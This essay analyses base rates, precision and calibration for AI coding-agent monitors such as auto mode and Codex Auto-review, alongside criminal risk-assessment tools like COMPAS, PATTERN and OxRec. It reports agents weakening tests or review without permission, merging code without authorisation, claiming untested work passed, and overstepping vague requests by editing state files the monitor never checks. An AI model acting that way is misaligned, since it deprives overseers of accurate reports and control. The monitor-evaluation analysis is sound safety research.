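The true base rates for auto mode and Auto-review are unpublished. But the share of actions a monitor flags limits how high the base rate can be, because the flags include all the harm the monitor catches. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, Auto-review denied 7 of 720 reviewed actions. If all seven denials were correct, and the monitor caught 90.3% of harmful actions as it did in their synthetic test, about eight of the 720 actions were harmful, or roughly 1 in 93. If any denials were mistaken, the true rate would be lower. This is a rough estimate from seven cases, but it suggests the top row of the table is closer to a worst case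 than to a typical one.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides the nearest direct measurement, using a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained severe "monitor evasion", meaning the agent weakened testing or review without the user's permission in a way that was flagrant or had serious consequences. For example, some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation. Another 1.8% contained severe overselling, such as reporting that tests had passed when nobody had run them. A pre-execution monitor couldn't do much about overselling, because a false report is usually a message to the user rather than an action that needs permission.

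These rates are per session, but a monitor evaluates individual actions. If we assume that 100 actions reach the monitor in every session and that each affected session has one harmful action, a rate of 1.9% of sessions would be about 1 in 5,300 actions, and auto mode's precision would be about 4%. The study's categories also differ from auto mode's block rules.

Measuring a rare behaviour has the same base-rate problem as flagging it. If the judge had wrongly labelled 1% of innocent sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% would be false positives. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second model argue against every severe finding before they accepted it, and by checking disagreements by hand.

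An operator can also raise the base rate of harm among reviewed actions by sending the monitor fewer harmless ones. Codex's sandbox lets 9,280 of 10,000 actions run without review. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful and all the harmful ones cross the sandbox boundary, then 1 in 720 reviewed actions is harmful. A monitor with auto mode's error rates would then have a precision of 22%, compared with 2% if it reviewed everything. In practice the gain would be smaller. Harmful actions can also run inside the sandbox, and the harmless actions that cross its boundary probably look more suspicious than the ones that stay inside, which would raise the false positive rate.

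### How false alarms add up

Developers notice false alarms per session rather than per action. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 33% in a session of 100 harmless actions and 55% in a session of 200 (1 − 0.996^200).

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll software company Gusto, included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checks. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the monitor stopped many dangerous actions at Gusto or almost none.

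Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a monitor misunderstands a project's deployment script, it may block that script every time the agent runs it, so false alarms will cluster in fewer sessions. Auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, which independent false alarms would cause only about once in 16 million sets of three checks. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the monitor has repeated one misunderstanding or that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous. A person can usually tell which, so it makes sense to ask the user at that point.

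### Base rates in the prediction of crime

In 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen pointed out that a psychological test can separate two groups better than chance and still lead to more wrong decisions than assuming that everyone belongs to the larger group.

By that standard, auto mode could fail. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, running without a monitor would result in 1,000 mistakes per million actions, all missed harms. Auto mode would make 4,166 mistakes, of which 170 would be missed harms and 3,996 would be false alarms. A monitor reduces total mistakes only if its precision is above 50%, which for auto mode requires a base rate above about 1 in 209. This calculation treats a false alarm and a missed harm as equally bad, which is rarely true.

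Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) later measured precision in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, which combined 73 samples with 24,847 people in 13 countries. They studied nine common tools, including the LSI-R and Static-99. Many published papers didn't report the necessary counts, so the team asked the original researchers, who supplied them for 43 of the 73 samples. About 24% of the people offended over an average of just over four years.

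The main analysis counted people as flagged if a tool rated them moderate or high risk. Tools for predicting violence flagged 92% of the people who went on to offend violently, but also 64% of those who didn't. Their median precision was 41%, so the studies recorded no later violent offence for most flagged people. A summary of the review, National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, gives the median precision as 23% for tools that predict sexual offending and 52% for tools that predict any offence.

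The violence tools' precision of 41% is much higher than auto mode's 17% or 2%, but most of it comes from the base rate, since 32% of people in the median sample offended violently. A flag multiplied the odds of violent offending by only 0.92/0.64, or about 1.4, which raised the probability from about a third to two fifths. The next table applies the two systems' error rates to the same base rates as a hypothetical calculation, since neither system could do the other's job.

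| Base rate | Precision with the violence tools' error rates | Precision with auto mode's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 17% |

The violence tools were more useful for identifying people at low risk. A median of 91% of the people they labelled low-risk did not offend violently, compared with about 68% of everyone in the median sample. However, such high figures are easy to reach when harm is rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time.

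The 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues expressed the same results in terms of decisions. The "number needed to detain" is the number of flagged people a court would have to hold to prevent one offence. It is 1 divided by the precision, so a precision of 41% gives 2.4, and the review reports a median of 2. The "number safely discharged" is the number of people labelled low-risk a court could release before one committed a violent act, and its median was 10. The review concluded from these results that the evidence did not support using the tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

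Auto mode would block about 6 actions for each harm prevented at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 49 at 1 in 10,000. This ratio is the equivalent of the number needed to detain.

The PSA's violence flag has the same problem. Only some arrests are for violence, so with equal error rates the violence flag would have lower precision than a flag for any new arrest.

### What the tests on agents found

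Researchers who study monitors have begun to report precision at realistic base rates, though they mostly learned about the base-rate problem from computer security and psychology, not criminology. Abbasi and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson, who described the problem in network intrusion detection in 2000.

One of the detectors used the tools an agent had called and simple features of its behaviour, such as session length. Its AUC of 0.879 is higher than that of any risk tool in the large independent studies. At a threshold fixed in advance, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.076 (about 12 false alerts for every true one) if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and 0.004 if 0.1% were.

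A detector that also used the order of the tool calls ranked sessions better, with an AUC of 0.936, but most of its flags were still false alarms. Its precision was 0.238 at the same 2% attack rate. It flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions, far fewer than before, but caught only 68% of the hijacked ones.

The choice of harmless cases mattered about as much as the base rate. The precision of 0.076 came from a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions were "hard negatives", designed to look suspicious. With the same detector, attacks and attack rate, the precision would be 0.117 (about one correct alert in nine) if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 0.039 (about one in 26) if they were all hard negatives. A published precision therefore means little without a description of the harmless cases as well as the attack rate.

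They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, and most of its flags were still false alarms at a 2% attack rate. Its own decision rule flags a session if any step is flagged, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each step. With an open Llama model, it flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision of 0.096, meaning that about one in ten flagged sessions would be hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama, precision rose to 0.320 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on AgentDrift. These tests scored finished sessions, so they show how many alerts an analyst would have to read, not how many actions a monitor would block.

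*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that see each step before it runs, but not the steps after it. It used language models to generate coding sessions based on 127 patterns of real incidents, such as data theft or hidden backdoors. Each "rogue" session had a harmless counterpart in which the agent did the same task properly.

A monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95.4% of the rogue sessions and 5.6% of the harmless ones. Its calculated precision was 0.60 if 8.1% of sessions were rogue, the proportion in the larger test set. A set of 847 text-matching rules caught 86% of the rogue sessions but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 0.089. An alert from those rules therefore raised the probability that a session was rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%.

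The precision of 0.60 is uncertain because the false positive rate comes from only 108 harmless sessions, of which the monitor flagged six. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 12%, which would put the precision between 42% and 76%. The precision also depends on the assumption that 8.1% of sessions are rogue. Felicia and colleagues call that share conservative because other tests have found higher failure rates, but researchers design many of those tests to provoke failures. If 1 session in 1,000 were rogue, the same monitor's precision would be under 2%.

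Precision can also mislead when it is counted by session, because a flag on a harmless early step counts as correct if the session later turns rogue. For each detected rogue session, the researchers checked whether the first flag came within three steps after the agent's first rogue step. It did in 89% of the language model's detections. The figure for the text-matching rules was only 23%, about the same as flagging a step at random, so most of their apparent successes were false alarms that happened to occur in rogue sessions.

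A combination of the two monitors did worse than the language model alone. The text-matching rules decided the high-confidence cases, and only the uncertain ones went to the language model. The combination still flagged 44% of harmless sessions, which gives a precision of about 13% at the 8.1% rate. Auto mode's second stage can clear any false alarm from the first, but the language model in this combination could not clear the rules' high-confidence false alarms because it never received them.

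*PreAct-Bench* calculated the precision of models that had to predict wrongdoing from its early steps, assuming a base rate of 8%. That is roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave.

| Model | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 14% | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no step-by-step reasoning | 27% | 0.892 |
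| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, no step-by-step reasoning | 32% | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 0.896 |

On the balanced version of the test, Gemma had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4. When 8% of cases are harmful, about two thirds of Gemma's flags would be wrong, while GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms. A benchmark in which half the cases are harmful can therefore favour a monitor that would raise many more false alarms in real use. GPT-5.4's perfect precision is also uncertain, because no false alarms in the test's 500 honest sequences is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 10% if 1 in 1,000 cases were harmful.

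The researchers counted a monitor as informative if it missed no more than 25% of dishonest sequences and at least 70% of its flags were correct at the 8% rate. None of the models met both conditions. Whether 70% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag.

### Is a monitor with low precision useless?

Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful. Let c be the loss from blocking a harmless action and L the loss from allowing a harmful one. Assume for simplicity that blocking a harmful action prevents the harm and causes no loss.

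If the monitor blocks the action, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, because the block is a mistake only when the action is harmless. If it allows the action, the expected cost is pL. Blocking is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + L)

If a wrong block and a missed harm are equally bad, the monitor should block an action when the probability of harm is above 50%, which also minimizes the total number of mistakes. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so the monitor should block some actions that are almost certainly harmless.

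At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, auto mode would make about 48 wrong blocks for each correct one, so about 98% of its blocks would be wrong. They would still be worthwhile on average if a missed harm is more than 48 times as bad as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes a minute, the harm only has to take more than 48 minutes to repair. Restoring a deleted production database could easily take longer than that, and a leaked password can't be made secret again.

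This depends on wrong blocks causing little disruption. Anthropic says that if each false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks. An overnight job with 200 checks would then have a 55% chance of failing because of a false alarm. Auto mode avoids this by telling the agent to find another way after a block.

Some blocks, however, lead to more than a single retry. After three of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex stopped to ask the user. That might delay the work by a few minutes if the user is at the keyboard, or overnight if the user has gone home. Interruptions can also frustrate users, and Trębacz and colleagues note that those who dislike them may switch to Full Access mode, in which Codex's environment enforces no restrictions and the monitor no longer blocks anything.

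If courts detained everyone flagged, a precision of 41% would mean about 1.4 wrongful detentions for each correct one. That is far better than 48 to 1, but a person wrongly detained may lose their job, home or contact with their children. A court that considered a wrongful detention as bad as a violent offence would need the probability of an offence to be above 50%, and the typical flag in the 2012 review fell short of that. If it considered a wrongful detention ten times as bad, it would need 91%. The studies also counted offences over an average of four years, so a court might have to hold people for years to prevent them.

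Agent monitoring and criminal risk assessment also differ in who suffers from mistakes. A developer who runs a monitor usually bears the losses from wrong blocks and much of the loss from missed harms, so they can weigh one against the other. In a courtroom, the defendant suffers from wrongful detention, while other people suffer from a crime. Choosing a threshold there means deciding how much harm to impose on some people for the safety of others, which error rates can't settle.

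The rule needs the probability that a particular action is harmful, but precision is an average over all flagged actions. Some flags are much more likely to be right than others, so blocking can be worthwhile on average even when some individual blocks aren't, and a monitor that reports only yes or no can't show which ones. The loss also varies between actions, so a single threshold is usually wrong. Stopping the deletion of a customer database should take much less evidence than stopping the deletion of a temporary file.

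### Blocking, asking and warning

A flag that doesn't justify one response may justify a milder one. A risk score too imprecise to justify jail could still justify texting the defendant a court reminder, which does almost no harm if the person would have come anyway. People who deploy monitors can similarly choose between stronger and milder responses to a flag.

The calculation can include asking a person. Suppose each interruption causes a loss of a, whether or not the action is harmful, and the person stops a share q of harmful actions and approves all harmless ones. The expected loss from asking is then a + p(1 − q)L, since some harmful actions still get through.

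Suppose that an interruption takes 2 minutes, a wrong block loses an hour by delaying a release, and a missed harm loses 1,000 minutes. If the reviewer would stop half of the harmful actions, the response that loses the least time on average depends on the probability of harm as follows.

| Probability of harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Allow |
| 0.4% to 10.4% | Ask |
| Above 10.4% | Block |

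If a reviewer stopped only 10% of harmful actions, asking for review would be the best choice only when an action's probability of harm was between 2% and 6%. If the reviewer stopped less than about 3.5% of harmful actions, asking would never be best. People who see mostly harmless requests may start to approve them by reflex, and would then stop fewer of the harmful ones.

Asking is also pointless if a wrong block is no worse than an interruption. The loss from asking is always at least a, and the loss from blocking is at most c, so when c is no larger than a, blocking is no worse than asking, whatever the probability of harm. This is a good argument for the design that both companies chose, in which the monitor blocks the action and lets the agent look for another way before anyone interrupts the user. It doesn't apply when the action has no alternative, such as a particular command that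 an agent must run to finish an urgent repair, because a wrong block could then be far worse than a question.

A warning is a suitable response to weak evidence that appears before any harmful act. In auto mode, a separate check looks for planted instructions when the agent reads a web page or file. If the check finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still lets the agent see the content. A false alarm therefore does very little harm, and the monitor can still block any dangerous action the agent attempts afterwards.

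Auto mode treats subagents in a similar way. The monitor can block the main agent from delegating a task. When the subagent returns its results, the monitor reviews everything the subagent did, but if it finds a problem it only attaches a warning for the main agent. By then the subagent has finished, and discarding the results would waste its work without undoing any of its actions.

Alerts that go to a security analyst need higher precision than automatic blocks, because someone has to read each one. At the 2% attack rate, the detector with a precision of 0.076 would produce 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 15 of them correct. If each alert took 15 minutes to investigate, the analyst would spend more than three hours for each hijacked session found. That much work might be acceptable at a bank but unreasonable for a hobby project.

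### Putting a limit on false alarms

An operator who can't estimate c, L or the base rate can still decide how many false alarms to tolerate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to set the threshold so that the false positive rate stays below a chosen limit. The paper applies the method to mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, not to agents' actions, but the method needs only a score for each step and a set of labelled examples.

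Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. Any alarm during a safe sequence counts as a false alarm, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole sequence and already allows for errors that add up over many steps.

The operator collects n safe sequences, tries different thresholds, and counts the sequences k that each threshold would wrongly flag. The simpler method, conformal risk control, chooses the strictest threshold for which

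(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next safe sequence will score worse than those in the sample. With 999 safe sequences and a limit of 1%, for example, the threshold may wrongly flag at most nine of them.

The method guarantees that the false positive rate stays within the limit on average across possible samples, but an unlucky sample could still produce a threshold with too many false alarms. The stronger method replaces the simple count with an upper confidence bound, which keeps the chance of exceeding the limit small, such as 5%. It needs more data and usually catches less. For a limit of 5%, the averaged guarantee needs at least 19 safe sequences, whereas Gao's calculation for a 95% guarantee required 59. For a limit of 0.4%, the averaged guarantee would need at least 249.

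In the experiments, both methods kept false alarms within their limits, but the amount of harm they caught depended on the quality of the score. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one data set when the score came from a model trained to detect harmful text as it appeared, but less than 80% in a set of recorded attacks by human testers when it came from a general safety model. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that needed almost no extra computation, based on how confident the model was in its own words. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong mathematical solutions, while a separate checking model caught more than 90%.

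Applying this to agents would require a graded score, which could be the probability that auto mode's first stage assigns to its one-token answer. Abbasi and colleagues similarly used the probability of AlignmentCheck's final "true" as a score.

When harm is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the operator limits false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of safe sessions, the most its operator allows, and 80% of harmful ones. If 1% of sessions are harmful, only about 14% of flags are correct. The operator could limit misses instead, but that requires labelled examples of real harm. By the same formula, 52 harmful cases would support a miss limit of 5% only if the threshold missed at most one of them, and auto mode missed about nine.

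The guarantees also assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will later evaluate. This assumption can fail as soon as an agent starts using unfamiliar tools.

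## Does a score keep its meaning in a new setting?

A risk tool or monitor can keep its ranking in a new setting but lose its calibration. Riskier people or actions still get higher scores, but the scores no longer match how often harm follows. A probation office can still use such a tool to focus on the riskiest tenth of its clients, but a court that detains everyone above a stated probability will be applying a different risk threshold from the one it chose.

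Criminologists can check calibration with the expected/observed ratio (E/O), which divides the predicted number of reoffenders by the actual number. A ratio of 1 means the totals match, and a higher ratio means the tool overpredicted reoffending. Fazel and colleagues give ratios of 1.90 and 1.30 for the two Static-99 studies that reported calibration.

In the first study, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 that the researchers observed. If the error was the same at every score, a man with a predicted risk of 19% had an actual risk of about 10%. Chance can't explain this, since the 95% interval for the ratio of predicted to observed reoffenders runs from 1.75 to 2.07. The interval for the second study runs from 0.87 to 1.96, so its result is compatible with both a perfect match and a prediction nearly twice as high as it should be. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not show that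 the scores had kept their meaning, because predictions that are too high for some people can cancel out predictions that are too low for others.

Users of Static-99R, the revised version, convert a score to a reoffending rate with norms, which are tables of how often earlier people with that score reoffended. The rate can depend on which people the tables include. *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* compared routine samples, which include everyone in a correctional system, with samples that officials had preselected as high-risk or high-need for reasons outside the scale. People in the routine samples reoffended less on average, but the difference was consistent only at low and moderate scores. At high scores, the five-year rates were about the same. Multiplying every prediction by the same number to adjust for this difference would therefore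 improve predictions at low and moderate scores but make them less accurate at high scores.

The tool's researchers deal with this by reissuing the norms. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaced a 2016 edition and gives updated five-year rates for routine samples and new ten-year rates. The legal scholar Slobogin, in *Principles of Risk Assessment*, argues that courts should insist on norms from a population that matches the people they are judging. His example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, whose Canadian norms made its use in the United States problematic until researchers had validated it there.

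### One tool in four countries

OxRec is the clearest example of how a tool can differ in the quality of its ranking and its calibration. Its developers built it on Swedish data, and researchers have since tested it in at least three other countries.

| Country | AUC for violent reoffending | Calibration before adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (released prisoners, two years) | 0.68 | Needed recalibration |
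| England (two years) | 0.71 | Predictions too low |
| Tajikistan | 0.69 | Predictions too low at every level of risk |

The largest test, reported in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), covered 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 on probation in the Netherlands. The favourable conclusion of *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* applies to a recalibrated version of the tool, not the Swedish original.

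*Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, the Tajik study, gives the formula before and after adjustment, so we can see how large the error was. OxRec calculates risk as

risk = 1 − S^exp(x)

where x is a weighted sum of the person's risk factors and S is the chance that someone with x = 0 does not reoffend. In Sweden S was 0.7992, so this person's risk was 20%. The value that fitted the Tajik data was 0.4708, which makes it 53%. A court in Tajikistan using the Swedish formula would have read a risk of about one in two as one in five, and the AUC of 0.69 would have given no warning.

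Resetting the baseline S changes every probability but leaves people in the same order. The Tajik researchers also had to shrink the weighted sum by about a fifth and re-estimate the effect of time spent in prison, so more than the baseline differed. Calibration was good after these adjustments, but this is weak evidence if it was measured on the same people whose outcomes set the new baseline. The next group of people released would provide a better test.

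Outsiders could do all this because OxRec's formula is public, which *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* cites as an advantage. A court can also recalibrate a secret tool by recording what happens to people at each score, but it can't see which part of the formula no longer fits.

### One tool over several years

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) scores people in American federal prisons. People in its minimum and low categories can earn five extra days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of programmes. The law that created the tool requires yearly revalidation, so PATTERN is one of the few risk tools whose calibration anyone can follow over time. The table combines figures from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) and the previous year's review, published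 by the Office of Justice Programs. Reoffending here means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

| Men, general reoffending tool | Released in fiscal 2018 | Released in fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 32,804 | 35,136 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| All men who reoffended | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Minimum risk | 10.5% | 9.6% |
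| Low risk | 32.7% | 31.4% |
| Medium risk | 61.2% | 58.9% |
| High risk | 79.6% | 77.5% |

The categories kept their meaning from one year to the next within one prison system. Each category's rate fell by one or two percentage points, roughly in line with the fall for all men.

The rearrest rate in the smallest category changed much more, but the change could be chance. Among women rated high-risk for violence, 37.0% had a new arrest for violence in the earlier group and 21.4% in the later one. Only about 1% of women were in that category, some 55 a year, so the difference comes to about eight women. Calibration is hardest to check for the highest scores because so few cases receive them, and those are often the cases that matter most.

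In April 2022, the US attorney general moved the boundaries between PATTERN's risk categories, which changed some men's labels even though nothing about the men had changed. A man with a score of 36 went from medium-risk to low-risk, and a man with a score of 50 went from high to medium. The first man could now qualify for the extra credits if his violence score was also low enough.

A new version of the tool had a similar effect. Reviewers had found mistakes in the data behind version 1.2, such as counting each day of work in the prison industries programme as a separate completed programme. The consultants re-estimated the tool and chose boundaries for version 1.3 that would reproduce the old categories as closely as possible. Most rates matched, but according to the Office of Justice Programs, the reoffending rate for women rated high-risk for violence was 31% under version 1.2 and 42%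 under version 1.3, in the same training data.

Everyday scoring can also differ from the scoring in the statistical model. The Bureau of Prisons counted people on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as enrolled, whereas the model had counted them as not participating. This affected 3,181 men, nearly a tenth of those in the 2018 group. The difference changed each man's score by only one point, and a woman's score on the general tool by three, but someone validating only the formula would not have found it.

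### The COMPAS dispute

A score can also mean different things for different groups in one place. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica analysed the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica called the tool biased. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

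Both sets of figures were right. They divide the same false alarms by different totals, and the base rate connects them. Write p for the base rate. Of all cases, a share p(1 − FNR) are harmful and flagged, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a share (1 − p)FPR are harmless and flagged, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of the second share to the first is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

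FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

Here are the Broward County figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

Putting the first three rows into the identity gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match the last row apart from rounding. The base rate, precision and miss rate together determine the false positive rate. Chouldechova concluded in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if two groups have different base rates and an imperfect tool has equal precision in both, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be the same across the groups.

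The same arithmetic applies to two software teams that share a monitor, although no source makes the comparison. Suppose that both teams want half of all blocks to be correct and both accept a miss rate of 17%. If 1% of the first team's actions are harmful, the monitor's false positive rate must be

0.01/0.99 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.83 = 0.84%

If 0.1% of the second team's actions are harmful, the monitor's false positive rate must be 0.08%, about ten times lower than for the first team, to reach the same 50% precision. If the false positive rate were 0.84% for both teams, precision would be 50% for the first team and 9% for the second. The second team might reasonably complain that the monitor is worse for them, even though its error rates are the same for both teams.

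These results depend on a threshold, but *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. It considers three conditions that seem fair: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who reoffend is the same in each group, and so is the average among those who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

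The reason takes only a few lines. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the base rate, so

pa + (1 − p)b = p, and therefore b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

Suppose a score is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, and reoffenders average 0.6 in both. Non-reoffenders must then average 0.40 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. When reoffenders have the same average in both groups, non-reoffenders can too only if prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 1 and every non-reoffender scoring 0.

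These theorems do not make every gap between groups unavoidable. PATTERN's general tool has a false positive rate of 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. Half of the Black men reoffended, and the published error rates imply that about 44% of the white men did. If 50% of the white men had reoffended, with the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rate would have been only about 24%. The difference in base rates therefore explains 5 to 10 of the 22 points, depending on which group's precision and miss rate are held fixed. The rest comes from the tool flagging Black men more readily, with fewer misses (23% against 37%) and lower precision (66% against 72%).

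Some of that is miscalibration. At the same PATTERN score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and the National Institute of Justice reports that this gap has been widening. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. On the violence tool, Black men were instead 4.9 points more likely to have a violent arrest than the score suggested. PATTERN's rates for all men are stable even though its errors for some racial groups run in opposite directions.

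### Calibrating for many groups

Developers can correct errors like these by calibrating within each group. One way is to fit a separate conversion from score to probability for each group. But people belong to many groups at once, and a tool could be calibrated for women and for people under 30 but not for women under 30. *Multicalibration* (2018), by Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, offers a method for large collections of overlapping groups. The procedure searches the collection for a group and a range of scores where predictions are too high or too low, adjusts those predictions, and repeats until no sizeable error remains.

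This procedure can correct predictions that are consistently wrong for an identifiable group. It can't equalise false positive rates between groups with different base rates, because Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies to calibrated tools. It also can't help a group that the developer didn't think to include, or one with too little data. PATTERN's 2019 sample included 96 Asian women, and only one had a new arrest for violence, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If arrests overstate one group's offending, the procedure will reproduce the overstatement.

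For a monitor, the groups might be teams, tools, programming languages or types of action, such as database deletions by database administrators. Correcting scores separately for each group raises fewer objections than giving people with the same criminal record different scores by race. But data is probably scarcer than in criminal risk assessment. A company with 50 teams and ten types of action has 500 combinations, and most may never have had a confirmed harmful action.

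### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

Everything so far assumes that the ranking still holds in the new setting. One independent test of auto mode suggests that it may not, at least on difficult requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for software operations tasks. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which targets the user meant, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. A request to clear out old builds, for example, might not say which ones count as old. The researchers judged whether the user had authorised each of 253 actions that changed something, then compared those judgements with how auto mode treated the actions.

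In tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on its own set of overeager actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". That seems right, since their prompts were ambiguous by design and most real requests presumably aren't.

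Part of the problem was that the monitor did not check every action. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the monitor, and 36.8% of the actions were such edits. When the agent couldn't find the command-line program it expected, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. On clean-up tasks, where this happened most, the miss rate reached 92.9%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study that used a later version of Claude Code, describes the same exemption for file operations.

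But the monitor also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Only one set of counts fits the published percentages.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Monitor allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Monitor never consulted | 51 | 42 |

The monitor blocked 27 of the 91 dangerous actions it reviewed, or 30%, and 22 of the 69 harmless ones, or 32%. On these tasks, a block therefore did not indicate whether an action was dangerous. It multiplied the odds of danger by 0.93, compared with about 208 under Anthropic's published rates. Changing the threshold or base rate could not fix this, because the monitor no longer ranked dangerous actions above harmless ones.

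This test covered a narrow set of requests and an early version of auto mode, which has since gained more context about the user's wishes. The right answer to a deliberately vague request is also debatable, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements. Still, most of auto mode's errors in Anthropic's own tests were misjudgements of what the user had agreed to, and nearly all of this test depends on that judgement. Teams that give their agents vague instructions should expect results closer to these than teams that give precise instructions.

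### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues, whose detectors raised mostly false alerts when attacks were rare, also tested what happens when the agent's tools change. Their detectors score finished sessions, so the results apply to pre-execution monitors only by inference. One detector combined ten features of the agent's behaviour with counts of how often it called each of 103 tools. The researchers kept the threshold fixed and hid a growing share of the tool names at test time, as if the agent had moved to a company with different software.

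| Share of tool calls with a known tool | AUC, tool counts and behaviour | AUC, behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.830 |
| 78% | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| 48% | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| 23% | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| 0% | 0.787 | 0.830 |

Once half the tool calls were unfamiliar, the detector no longer outperformed a simpler one that ignored tools. Its ability to rank harmful sessions above harmless ones declined gradually, but its false positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657. A detector that read the order of the tool calls did even worse. Its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737. An operator who chose it for its test results would have seen it flag about three quarters of harmless sessions.

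This happened because the combined detector's training had included almost no sessions without known tools, and its formula happened to treat the resulting row of zeros as suspicious. It shifted the score of every such session toward "attack" by the same amount, whether or not anything was wrong. In the detector that read sequences, training had never set the value for "unknown tool". When the researchers also hid some tools at random during training, that detector's false positive rate stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 however many tools they hid later, but its AUC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

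None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift could distinguish hijacked from harmless sessions on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, where their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined detector flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones. The same kinds of detector reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on AgentDojo, so the task was possible. One detector had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, largely by recognising the templates used to generate the sessions.

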